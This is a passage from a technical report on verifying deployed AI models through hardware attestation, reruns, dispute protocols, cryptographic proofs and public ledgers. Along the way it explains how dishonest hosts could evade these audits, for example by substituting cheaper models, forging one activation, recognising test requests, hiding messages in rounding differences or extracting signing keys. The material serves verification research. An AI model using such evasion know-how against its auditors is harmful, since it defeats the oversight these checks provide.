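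The first such test with real secrets followed in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two outside organizations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and Google saw neither their questions nor the model's answers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the parties used attestation to approve the code before any secrets entered the protected area, and that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run.

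Google DeepMind (2026) presents the method as a way to keep test questions from influencing later models. But the test ran on Google's own cloud, so the company being evaluated also controlled the data center. The evaluators' secrets were protected from Google only to the extent that the chips could prevent the data center's operator from reading them.

A private test also doesn't show that customers later get the model that passed it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) add a way to check this. A fresh TEE runs the test, releases only the overall score, and signs it together with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The signed result goes into a public log. The TEE that serves customers then loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the log, and signs each answer together with the prompt and the score. A customer who receives a harmful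 answer can show the signed answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The researchers tested the design on Amazon's cloud with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. Amazon's TEEs did not include graphics chips, so the model ran on an ordinary processor.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four processor cores, inside a TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
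| Four processor cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip, no TEE, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

The TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to get the same four cores. Running the model without a graphics chip had already multiplied the cost by almost 22. In total, the protected test cost about 48 times as much per token as an unprotected one on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on graphics chips with built-in protection.

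Other figures for such chips are even lower. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured less than 1% extra delay on an unaudited prototype running a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Trask and colleagues cite a performance loss of less than 5%. Computation is therefore a minor part of the cost of a private audit when the model fits on one protected graphics chip.

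An auditor who distrusts one chip maker can repeat the test on another maker's hardware. A forger would then have to break both systems to fake matching results. But each extra system receives its own copy of the weights and questions, and one weak system is enough to leak them. Schnabl and colleagues note this trade-off between confidence in the score and secrecy.

### Attackers who can open the server

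The makers of this hardware promise limited protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote a definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which the aim is to make access to protected data economically or logically unviable for the machine's owner. This is a lower standard than making access impossible. *AViD Workshop 2026* also reports that these systems typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

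Researchers have broken such protections. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks, including a 2025 one by De Meulemeester and colleagues that exploits physical access to a server's memory. Schnabl and colleagues nevertheless say their own design resists physical attackers, reasoning that the chip encrypts its memory. Such attacks make this claim look too strong. At best, it holds for a particular generation of hardware until someone finds another flaw.

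An attacker who reads the memory of one server gets the prompts and weights on that server, but one who extracts a signing key can issue false reports for other machines as well, until the maker revokes the key. A host that wanted to swap models would therefore need to extract only one key, from a machine it owns and can take apart with no time limit.

Apple is unusual in planning for physical attackers. Only a small share of Private Cloud Compute's servers can read any given request, and a relay run by an outside company hides the user's IP address. An attacker who breaks into one server gets a few requests from unknown people and can't direct a particular person's requests to that server. This protects individual users well but would do little for an auditor whose questions all go to one machine.

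Governments are the hardest to check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but it rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness scores, agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two.

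### Models spread over many chips

Large models are also harder to protect because they have to be split across many chips, and the links between the chips must be secure too. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up 800 gigabytes, which requires at least ten 80-gigabyte chips. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that one model could not be split across protected H100s, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of their design. Trask and colleagues warn that even with encrypted links, the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model.

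The AVID workshop's organisers still judged in May 2026 that current systems were generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Google's service suggests that this obstacle can be overcome. It runs recent Gemini models on TPUs, and its servers attest to one another and encrypt the traffic between them. However, Google relied largely on its own chips, whose protection it describes as comparable to that of a typical TEE, so an outsider has to trust the same company as AI developer, chip maker and host. Apple's use of Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres divides that trust among several companies.

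### Sealed enclosures, open designs and verified software

One defense against physical attacks is an enclosure that blocks tampering or at least records it. Apple's sealed servers have a tamper switch. At the AVID workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from changes in the hardware's physical properties. Detection is useful against an attacker who needs to stay hidden, such as a host with a reputation to lose. It is less useful for protecting weights, because a thief may already have them by the time the tampering is detected.

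Others want chips that outsiders can inspect. At the same workshop, Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, outlined ways to develop open-source hardware for this purpose. The blockchain industry wants trustworthy chips for its own use. Allen and colleagues report that systems using secure hardware assemble nearly half of Ethereum's blocks, the batches in which the network processes transactions. An open design would let outsiders search for flaws and hidden ways for data to get out. They would still need evidence that the factory had built that design, which they could get, for instance, by taking apart randomly chosen chips.

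Enclosures don't stop attackers who exploit software flaws, as happened at Phala, where the hardware worked as designed. Kang's group has therefore begun to prove mathematically what the software inside a TEE can and can't do. One of its systems, Bastion, covers the compiled form of llama2.c, a small program for running Llama 2 models. The proof shows that the program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel. It holds for any weights in the supported 7-billion-parameter format, but doesn't show that the answers are correct.

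The group's other system, Verity, covers correctness too, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It proves that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and goes only to the customer who asked. Inference programs reuse memory to save time, so without this guarantee one patient's medical record could influence the next customer's answer, even if the program never reads memory it isn't allowed to use.

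Both systems handle models far smaller than the leading ones. Commercial inference software is also much larger than llama2.c, and each of its frequent changes could require new proof work. Anthropic's small loader would be an easier target for this method because most of the code that changes is outside it.

### The same request with a zero-knowledge proof

Attestation with a 5% overhead would add three minutes to an hour of inference on one graphics chip. FlashProve, which needs 72 times as much computation as processing the same requests, would add about three days. Attestation identifies the program instead of proving each calculation, so it also works with floating-point arithmetic, random sampling of tokens and long documents, which FlashProve can't yet handle.

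In return for the extra overhead, the customer has to trust fewer parties. A FlashProve proof is just as convincing if the host designed the chips, owns the building and has stolen every signing key in it. The customer relies on the hash functions, the mathematics and the program that checks the proof. But the proof does not hide the prompt from the host, which reads it to produce an answer. Attestation, despite its weaknesses, is therefore more relevant to a customer who worries mainly about what happens to the prompt.

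A host could attest every answer and also generate cryptographic proofs for a random 1 in 1,000. The proofs would add about 7% to its computing costs, and a stolen key would no longer be enough to hide routine model substitution.

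## Recomputation, sampling and dispute protocols

The simplest way to check an answer is to run the same model on the same prompt again and compare the results. This also takes the least computation, about as much as the original request, compared with about 72 times as much for a FlashProve proof. The host records its prompts and answers, an auditor picks some at random, and a machine the auditor trusts reruns them. This works only if rerunning an honest host's prompts produces the same answers.

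### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Hosts usually pick tokens with some randomness, but their choices are easy to repeat if they record the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. Rounding is harder to repeat, because it depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order depends on what else the server is doing.

A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. For each operation, the serving software chooses a kernel, a small program for the graphics chip, based partly on the batch's size. If few requests are waiting, it may split one long sum among idle parts of the chip. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them one at a time, 100.4 rounds to 100 each time, and the total is 100. If it adds them in two pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8, and the total rounds to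 101.

In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this varying load as the main reason that hosted models give inconsistent answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a popular program for serving models, and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

### What identical answers cost

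Engineers can remove the effect with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. These kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the load. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), Thinking Machines' first version slowed inference by 61.5%, and SGLang's version reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead" for such kernels.

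Larger models under heavier load can slow down much more. Xin and colleagues tested models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, each spread over four H100s. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. The host has to tune those choices for its expected traffic and then keep them fixed. Settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic can be about four times slower.

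*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, which makes output deterministic only for the requests that need it. It generates tokens at normal speed, checks them with a deterministic pass and redoes any that differ. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers, but an auditor who chooses which requests to check afterwards needs all of them to be repeatable.

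Deterministic modes don't always deliver identical results either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared, bit by bit, the scores that models gave to every possible next token. Most of the deterministic settings they tried in vLLM and SGLang passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four settings produced mismatches in every kind of test on Gemma 3 4B. One kind of test compared generating an answer token by token with processing the finished answer in a single pass, which auditors can do to save time. With one SGLang setting, the two methods agreed at only 3 of 384 positions, even on Llama. Qin and colleagues also built an engine, Vosti, with machine-checked proofs that such differences can't occur, subject to stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than the standard modes.

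### Recording the conditions instead

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that hosts can keep their fast kernels if they record the conditions of each run. The auditor needs to know the chip model, the exact weights, how the host split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. With these fixed, repeated runs on unmodified software gave identical results, even on different chips of the same model. The exceptions were some AI models with integer-quantised weights, whose kernels let parallel units add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

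The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. For the attention part of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, it matched the real chip on all of about 71 million intermediate values. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models or training.

Exact matching also makes cheating harder. If an auditor accepts small differences as rounding, a dishonest host can hide messages in them or run modified software. With exact matching, the rounding errors become a fingerprint of the hardware and software, and they can reveal that a host secretly processed extra requests in the same batch. Extra requests can be detected this way only when batch size affects the result. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Batch-invariant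 kernels remove the effect entirely.

### How many answers to rerun

If a host substitutes a cheaper model on 5% of requests and an auditor reruns 1 in 1,000, each request has a 0.00005 chance of exposing the host. By the same formula as for sampled proofs, the chance of at least one detection after n requests is

1 − (1 − 0.00005)^n.

The chance that the auditor has rerun at least one request answered by the substitute is about 39% after 10,000 requests, 95% after 60,000 and over 99% after 100,000. At 60,000 requests, the auditor has rerun about 60, and on average three of those were answered by the substitute.

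The chance of catching a dishonest host depends on the number of reruns, not the amount of traffic. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 reruns have a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1% of its records. For requests of 6,000 tokens and a model with 100 billion active parameters, these reruns take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind one day's traffic on OpenRouter. About 30 server processors could complete them in a day, even with software that imitates the chips.

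Rerunning 1 request in 1,000 adds about 0.1% to the host's computation. Making answers repeatable with a method that slows every request by 4% would add far more overhead than the reruns, so recording the batch size instead is attractive where it works.

The calculation assumes that the log is complete and accurate. A host could leave out substituted requests, or log the answer the real model would have given instead of the one it sent. If the host signs each answer, customers who keep the signed copies can expose both tricks. For checks between rival states, Cankaya would use network devices that hash all traffic, like those proposed for training audits. A complete log also conflicts with zero data retention. A host could keep only hashes and ask customers to supply the text of sampled requests, but then the audit would depend on their cooperation.

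The host must also commit to the whole log before the auditor draws the sample, so that it can't predict which entries will be checked. If the auditor sends special test requests instead, the host may recognise them and use the proper model only for those.

Finally, the calculation assumes that comparisons are free of errors. At the 2.5% mismatch rate that Xin and colleagues measured, an honest host would have a 78% chance of failing at least one of 60 reruns if the auditor compared final answers and ignored the effect of load. Comparing final answers can also delay detection, because a cheap model often gives the same short answer as an expensive one. If this happened half the time, the auditor would need 120,000 requests instead of 60,000 to reach a 95% chance of detection. Comparing a hash of the model's last intermediate results avoids this problem, because two different models almost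 never produce identical numbers there.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A customer who can't rerun a large model can pay two providers to do the same job and compare their results. If the results differ, someone has to find out which provider is wrong without repeating the whole job. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for this that cryptographers call refereed delegation. Most of the team works at Gensyn, a company building a decentralised network for machine learning, and two are at New York University.

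Suppose two providers each train a model for 8,000 steps from the same starting point and report different final weights.

1. Each provider sends the referee 20 hashes of its saved states, one for every 400 steps. The referee looks for the first difference and finds that the providers agree at step 2,400 but not at step 2,800.
2. Both rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20. They then rerun the first disputed group of 20 and send a hash for every step. The referee now knows the first step on which they disagree.
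3. For that step, each provider sends a list of hashes, one per operation, covering the operation's type, inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
4. If the providers used different operations, the referee consults the agreed program. If their inputs differ, the referee checks which input matches the data the providers had already agreed on. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that one operation.

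Each provider reruns 421 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%. The hash of each saved state is the root of a Merkle tree over the list of operations, so a provider can't submit a list that contradicts its earlier hashes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes, so the customer can often act as the referee. The method also works for inference.

Honest providers must get identical results even on different chips, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of every addition. Inference with Llama 3.1 8B on an 80-gigabyte A100 took 98% longer with RepOps. Two providers using it therefore need about four times as much computing time as one working normally. Arun and colleagues contrast this with cryptographic proofs, which they say take more than 10,000 times as much computation as the task itself. FlashProve has since narrowed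 that gap considerably. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip per provider, while large models usually run at lower precision on many chips.

The customer gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. If both cheat and report the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. This could happen without collusion if both switched to the same quantised model to save money. If both cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a data centre.

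### Deposits and unchallenged results

Verde can identify a cheat but doesn't specify a penalty. Many related designs require the provider to lock up a deposit, which it loses if someone proves that its result was wrong. The referee in these designs is often a program on a blockchain. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, give the condition under which cheating doesn't pay:

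(1 − P) × G < P × L,

where P is the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating and L the deposit. If a substitution saves one cent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection, a deposit of $10 is enough. If altering one answer is worth $1 million to the provider, the same chance of detection calls for a deposit of about $1 billion. Like sampling, deposits deter routine cost-cutting much better than rare, valuable fraud.

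Many of these designs also avoid running every job twice. One provider publishes a result, and anyone may recompute it and challenge it within a fixed period, typically seven days. Challengers put up a bond of their own, which discourages false accusations. If nobody challenges the result in time, it becomes final even if it is wrong.

The arrangement depends on challengers recomputing results, which costs money, and they earn a reward only when they catch a cheat. If providers are nearly always honest, checking loses money and people may stop doing it, which would make cheating safe again. Chan and colleagues assume that an active challenger makes detection nearly certain. They also include a safeguard that needs no challenger, in which a random draw forces the provider to produce a zero-knowledge proof for under 1% of results. To avoid the week's delay, users can provisionally accept a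 result that comes with a hardware attestation.

### Checking a random path through the model

A sampling check can also test small parts of the computation behind a single answer, so it doesn't need a second provider. Anchuri and colleagues have the host commit to all the activations it computed to produce the answer. Each activation is a weighted sum of activations from the layer before, passed through a simple function. The verifier picks one number in the output at random, and the host opens it along with the activations and weights that produced it. The verifier redoes this one calculation, picks one of the input activations at random, and repeats the process back to the prompt.

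The researchers first considered checking isolated activations but found that models differ very little in their early layers, so most such checks would pass. A path always includes the later layers, where models differ more, and it ends at the prompt, which the host can't change.

The team compared this method with zkLLM on the same computer, using Llama-2-7B:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
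| Host's time | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 388.3 seconds to prove |
| Proof size | about 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |
| Verifier's time | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |

The proof is larger partly because the verifier has only a commitment to the weights, so the host must also send the weights that lie along the path. The proof therefore isn't zero-knowledge, and every check reveals a little more of the model.

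The method is much faster but gives a weaker guarantee. The formal result covers a host that runs another real model and commits honestly to that model's activations. Because the other model has different weights throughout, its activations fail the calculations in many places, and checking almost any path will reveal the substitution. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this for Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. But the guarantee applies only if the two models' answers differ by more than a set amount, so it may not cover a quantised copy that answers almost exactly like the original.

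A host that fabricates activations can be much harder to catch. It can run the correct model up to a late layer, change one number, and calculate everything after that correctly from the changed number. The answer may now be different, but only one calculation in the record is wrong. If the layer has N numbers, a random path has a 1/N chance of including the wrong one. Layers in Llama-2-7B have at least 4,096 numbers, so reaching a 95% chance of detection could take more than 12,000 paths.

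The researchers tried several ways of forging activations for Llama-2-7B. In about 3.5 million path checks of one attack, the forged values never came close to the true ones. This is encouraging, but the attacks tried to reconstruct a whole set of plausible activations rather than concentrate the change in a single number. The researchers leave protection against arbitrary forgeries of language-model answers as an open problem.

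### Hidden test tokens

Services that already keep prompts encrypted, for instance through secure multi-party computation, can use the same secrecy to check the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes one version, in which the customer inserts a few test tokens, such as three, at random positions in the prompt and prevents them from influencing the rest of the text. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests. It returns the model's scores at every position, and the customer compares the scores for the test tokens with a list of correct values.

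In a 100-token prompt, the provider has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all three positions. Rounding differences between honest runs produced a distance between scores of at most 10.9, while a single step of fine-tuning produced at least 471. An auditor can therefore tolerate rounding errors and still catch small changes to the weights.

A provider can cheat by processing only some of the tokens. If it skips one at random, it passes about 97% of the time but saves almost nothing, and if it skips half, it passes about one time in eight. The test tokens add only 3% to a 100-token prompt, but the encryption is slow, so the method makes sense mainly for customers who already want encryption for privacy. It also requires public weights and a trusted party to prepare the list of correct scores.

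### What the verifier has to hold

| Method | What the verifier needs | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The weights, or a trusted replica of the host's system | A complete log and an unpredictable sample |
| Dispute protocol | Access to the program and starting data, and enough computing power for one operation | At least one honest provider |
| Random path | A commitment to the weights | A host that substitutes a real model and doesn't forge activations |
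| Hidden test tokens | A trusted list of correct scores | Encryption that hides the test tokens |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights | A sound proof system |

Recomputation is the obvious choice for open-weight models, because anyone who can afford the hardware can hold the weights. Developers of closed models won't give customers a copy. They might accept a replica in a guarded room, where an auditor can rerun requests without taking the weights away, but this would give thieves a second place to attack. A public commitment avoids that risk, but an auditor who has only the commitment must either accept the gaps in a random-path check or pay for a zero-knowledge proof.

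## Blockchains and other public ledgers

Zero-knowledge proofs and random-path checks start from a commitment that the host has published, and recomputation needs a log that the host can't edit afterwards. Where the host publishes the commitment or log therefore matters. If it only posts a signed file on its own website, it can sign a new commitment and backdate it, or give an auditor one file and customers another. It can also delete a file and deny that it ever existed, unless someone kept a copy.

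A ledger removes most of this freedom. It fixes the order of entries and roughly when each one arrived, gives everyone the same list, and prevents anyone from removing an entry unnoticed. A blockchain can do all this, but so can a simpler tool called a transparency log.

### How outsiders check a log's operator

A single organisation can run a transparency log, because outsiders can catch it if it changes past entries. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, protects web browsing. A browser recognises a bank's website by its certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority states that a certain public key belongs to the bank. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves certificates for Google's sites. Authorities now submit certificates to public logs, where Google can search for any that it didn't request.

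The log is a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs and dates the root. If a log with four entries has the root h1234, then after four more entries the root is H(h1234, h5678). An outsider who kept the old root asks for h5678, hashes the two values together and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the new log still contains the first four entries, unchanged and in the same order. Even with a billion entries, this check needs only about thirty hashes.

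The signed roots also date the entries. If a commitment is missing from Monday's log but present in Tuesday's, it was added between the two. This shows that the commitment existed by Tuesday, but not when the developer made it.

A dishonest operator could still show auditors one log and customers another, just as a provider can issue two commitments. Each log would pass the check, so someone has to compare the signed roots that auditors and customers received. Conflicting roots would prove that the operator had shown them different logs.

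### What a blockchain adds to a log

A blockchain is a ledger with no single operator. Many computers, called nodes, keep copies of it and follow a fixed procedure to agree on each new batch of entries. As long as enough nodes are honest, two conflicting versions can't both be accepted.

The nodes can also run small programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. Many dispute protocols hold deposits this way. A smart contract can take a provider's deposit if the provider cheats, whereas a log can only record the cheating.

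Blockchains also resist censorship. A log's operator can refuse an entry, but a blockchain user needs only some of the nodes to accept it. Allen and colleagues write that this censorship resistance should in principle hold even if an adversary controls some of the nodes. They add that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other blockchains have had several. They also say that many projects are decentralised in name only.

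These benefits require a lot of computation, because every node repeats the same work. Running a large language model in a smart contract, or storing its weights on a blockchain, is impractical. Most blockchains are also public, so prompts and patient records have to be stored elsewhere. In practice, the blockchain holds hashes, payments and sometimes proofs. The extra computation makes sense mainly when the parties can't find an operator they all accept.

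### Four cases

Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could publish hashes of their open-weight models on a blockchain, so that users can check that they have the genuine version. Sigstore's public log already does much the same for signed models. Most developers and users have little reason to reject its operator, which can't forge a developer's signature and would risk exposure if it deleted an entry. A publisher might reject the log if a government wanted to suppress the model and could order the operator to refuse the entry. Rival states might also reject a log on the other's territory, but each could keep a copy and sign the same root hashes, which doesn't require tokens or smart contracts.

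**A hospital's AI decisions.** DeepMind considered a similar case in 2017, when it was processing patient data for British hospitals. In *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit*, Suleyman and Laurie (2017) announced a plan to log every use of the data and the reason for it, such as checking a blood test for signs of acute kidney injury. They chose a Merkle tree over a blockchain because hospitals and national bodies could be trusted to verify the log. They also objected that blockchains used too much energy, by some estimates as much as Cyprus did. That objection has weakened since Ethereum stopped using energy-intensive mining in 2022, but the point about trusted institutions still holds.

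Suleyman and Laurie thought uses of the data that never reached the log were a harder problem. They expected to need both formal proofs about the software and expert audits of the code and data centres to rule these out. A blockchain would need the same safeguards, since its nodes can record only what the hospital's software sends them.

Suppose two strangers each bet $1,000 on whether a company will release a product by June. They send the money to a smart contract and agree on a model, a question and a news site. In June, someone submits an article from that site, the model's verdict and a proof that the model produced that verdict. The contract checks the proof and pays the winner.

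Two strangers who want an AI model to settle a bet by reading an article can use a bookmaker instead if they both accept one. If they live in different countries and trust no common institution, a blockchain contract can hold the stakes, which a log can't do. They also need an oracle, a service that brings outside data to the blockchain. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can show that an article came from the agreed site, but not that the article is true. Blockchain payments are irreversible, so if the model misreads the article, the wrong person keeps the money.

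*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) describes ERC-8033, a proposed Ethereum standard that would use a council of AI agents as the oracle. The agents put up deposits and commit to their answers before revealing them, so they can't copy one another. Using several agents would reduce the risk from one bad answer, but agents built on the same model could all make the same mistake.

Networks such as Theta and Akash let owners of graphics chips rent out computing power to strangers over a blockchain. An ordinary company could run such a market, as Uber does for rides. The argument for using a blockchain instead is that a company could raise its fees, exclude people or set prices that favour itself. Allen and colleagues cite research showing that sellers can do worse when a marketplace sets prices to maximise its own revenue. A blockchain could therefore help some buyers and sellers, but many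 will be happy with a company.

Paying providers is also easier than checking their work. A smart contract can't verify by itself that a provider ran the job, so the customer still needs a proof, an attestation or a second provider. Providers may also lie about their hardware. Allen and colleagues warn that if a network pays more for well-connected machines, an owner could present one machine as many small ones to collect more.

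### The advocates' case

The strongest argument for decentralised AI is about the concentration of power. *Checks and balances* is a GPT-4-era essay from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies. It observes that developers trained their models on an enormous amount of public text, but only a few people own and control the results. It calls for more open-source models. For developers who want to keep their weights private, it proposes zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check on a blockchain.

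Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *TRUST* that the companies that control access to the models also define safety standards and settle disputes, and that a central auditor is a single point of failure. Their proposed system splits a model's written reasoning into pieces and sends them to software checkers, language models and human experts. The auditors vote, with larger deposits giving their votes more weight, and the system records the decisions on a blockchain. The researchers conclude from a mathematical analysis that the results stay correct even if 30% of the participants are malicious.

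Advocates also worry about coercion. A government can order one operator to block a customer or shut down a service, but it would struggle to do the same to nodes in dozens of countries. A smart contract can also act on a verified answer and release payment without a middleman who could withhold it.

The argument about coercion is convincing for records and payments but much weaker for closed models. A developer that posts proofs about its model on a blockchain still owns the weights and can change the price or withdraw the model at any time. Control would shift only if other people could run or train capable models themselves. Some advocates also want the public to vote on how AI systems should behave, but Allen and colleagues note that such votes don't require a blockchain.

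Better auditing does not require a blockchain. Huang and colleagues give the example of two models that calculate a patient's stroke risk. Both correctly reach a score of 2, but one confuses the patient's age with other numbers and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test. A record of the scores alone would not show these errors. This is a good reason to examine a model's reasoning, but a hospital could hire reviewers to do it. In the team's tests, the system's accuracy was 72.4%, which was better than the alternatives but low enough that a permanent record of its verdicts would contain many mistakes.

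### Loans and on-chain proofs

Lending is one of the more plausible uses for zkML on a blockchain. A lender would put its funds in a smart contract along with a commitment to its credit-scoring model. The model would score an applicant's financial data, and the contract would release the loan only if it received a valid proof that the score was high enough. As a16z crypto explains, applicants could then confirm that the lender used the same model for everyone. The proof would also keep their financial data off the public blockchain.

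The lender still has to know that the financial data are real. Allen and colleagues propose fetching them directly from the applicant's bank through a privacy-preserving oracle. This would make fraud harder, because the applicant could influence the figures only through real transactions. But whoever runs the model to produce the proof can read the data. To avoid this, a16z crypto suggests that the lender publish the model and let applicants produce the proofs themselves. Applicants could then study the model and look for ways to game it.

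When a16z crypto wrote its essay, the EZKL toolkit could handle models with up to 100 million parameters, and the company Modulus Labs had tested proof systems on models with up to 18 million. A simple credit-scoring model is much smaller than either. One demonstration at an Ethereum conference was a scavenger hunt in which players proved that their photographs matched the organiser's. Large language models are harder to use because their proofs are large. A FlashProve proof is almost 19 megabytes, which is impractical for every node to download and check. For proofs of this general kind, a16z crypto describes a remedy, which is to produce a second, much shorter proof that the first one is valid.

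An ordinary bank wouldn't need the blockchain, because it could publish its commitment in a transparency log and send each applicant a proof. The smart contract matters when the loan itself is on a blockchain and no employee approves it.

### Registries for models and agents

Ethereum developers are also writing standards for registering AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Xia, Li and colleagues describe several. ERC-8004 provides registries for an agent's identity, its reputation and checks of its work. ERC-8126 lets agents register themselves and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. ERC-7857 represents an agent as a token its owner can hold, with encrypted model parameters and other data attached.

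Only two of the 13 standards that deal directly with AI or agents had reached final status when Xia, Li and colleagues surveyed them. Developers often adopt drafts, but the survey names PAN Network as one of the few projects that explicitly implement ERC-8004.

Some projects also give agents a blockchain wallet and call them autonomous. Allen and colleagues object that a wallet only lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, which ordinary payment systems also allow. The operator can still switch the agent off. They do see one advantage, which is that a blockchain can be neutral, treating payments from agents and people alike.

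### The IC3 argument about records

A registry entry is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. This is Allen and colleagues' main objection to the common claim that recording a model's training data and answers on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. They give four reasons to doubt the claim as it applies to training.

1. A record of provenance is not proof of provenance. A developer can register a list of licensed books and train on pirated ones, and the blockchain will preserve the false list perfectly.
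2. Even an accurate list doesn't determine how the model behaves, because the training procedure and the computers also affect the result.
3. Even someone who knew the data, the procedure and the computers couldn't confirm that they produced these weights, because most training involves randomness that makes exact repetition infeasible.
4. Even with the weights in hand, nobody has a generally effective way to find a backdoor that someone planted during training.

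The third reason is too strong, because developers can make training exactly repeatable, as Google did for its first Gemini model, though this is expensive and most developers don't do it. The other three reasons hold up, and the first is enough to refute the claim.

Suppose a host records on a blockchain that model X received question Y and gave answer Z. The entry shows that someone submitted this statement at a certain time, but not that X ran. The host could have used a cheaper model and written X in the entry. To rule this out, the host would need to add an attestation or a cryptographic proof.

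Records of photographs and videos have the same weakness. Some cameras sign each picture they take, and some projects store hashes of the signed records on a blockchain. Someone could display an AI-generated image on a good screen and photograph it with one of these cameras. The signature would be genuine and the blockchain entry accurate, but the picture would show a scene that never happened.

This objection applies to projects that offer the record itself as the evidence. A contract that checks a proof before it acts, as in the bet or the loan, avoids the objection because the proof shows that the model ran and the blockchain handles the money.

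The critics have ties to the blockchain industry. IC3's industry and foundation partners funded the survey, and Ari Juels, one of its editors, is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which develops oracles. These ties make their scepticism about blockchain records more persuasive, but they are also a reason to be cautious about their enthusiasm for oracles.

Supporters of blockchains have little field evidence. *Infusion of Blockchain to Establish Trustworthiness in AI Supported Software Evolution* (Naserameri and Rilling, 2026) reviews research on AI tools for programmers and highlights six recent studies that used blockchains to make such tools more trustworthy. The review concludes that blockchains help by making data unchangeable and developers accountable, but it also finds inconsistent definitions of trust and little testing in real use.

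### Training a model over the internet

If groups of volunteers or small companies could train leading models together, the argument about power would become much stronger. The main technical obstacle is slow internet connections. In the simplest method, each participant has a copy of the model, and all of them exchange updates for every weight after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model with 671 billion weights, one exchange over a typical home connection would take about eight days, and a full training run would take around 5,000 years.

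Covenant-72B, the largest model that Allen and colleagues know of from a decentralised network, shows how much developers can reduce this traffic. It has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Covenant-72B*. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, calculated how much each weight had changed, and divided the changes into blocks of 4,096. Participants sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and each exchange for the whole model from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Participants carried over most of the unsent changes to the next exchange, so little was lost.

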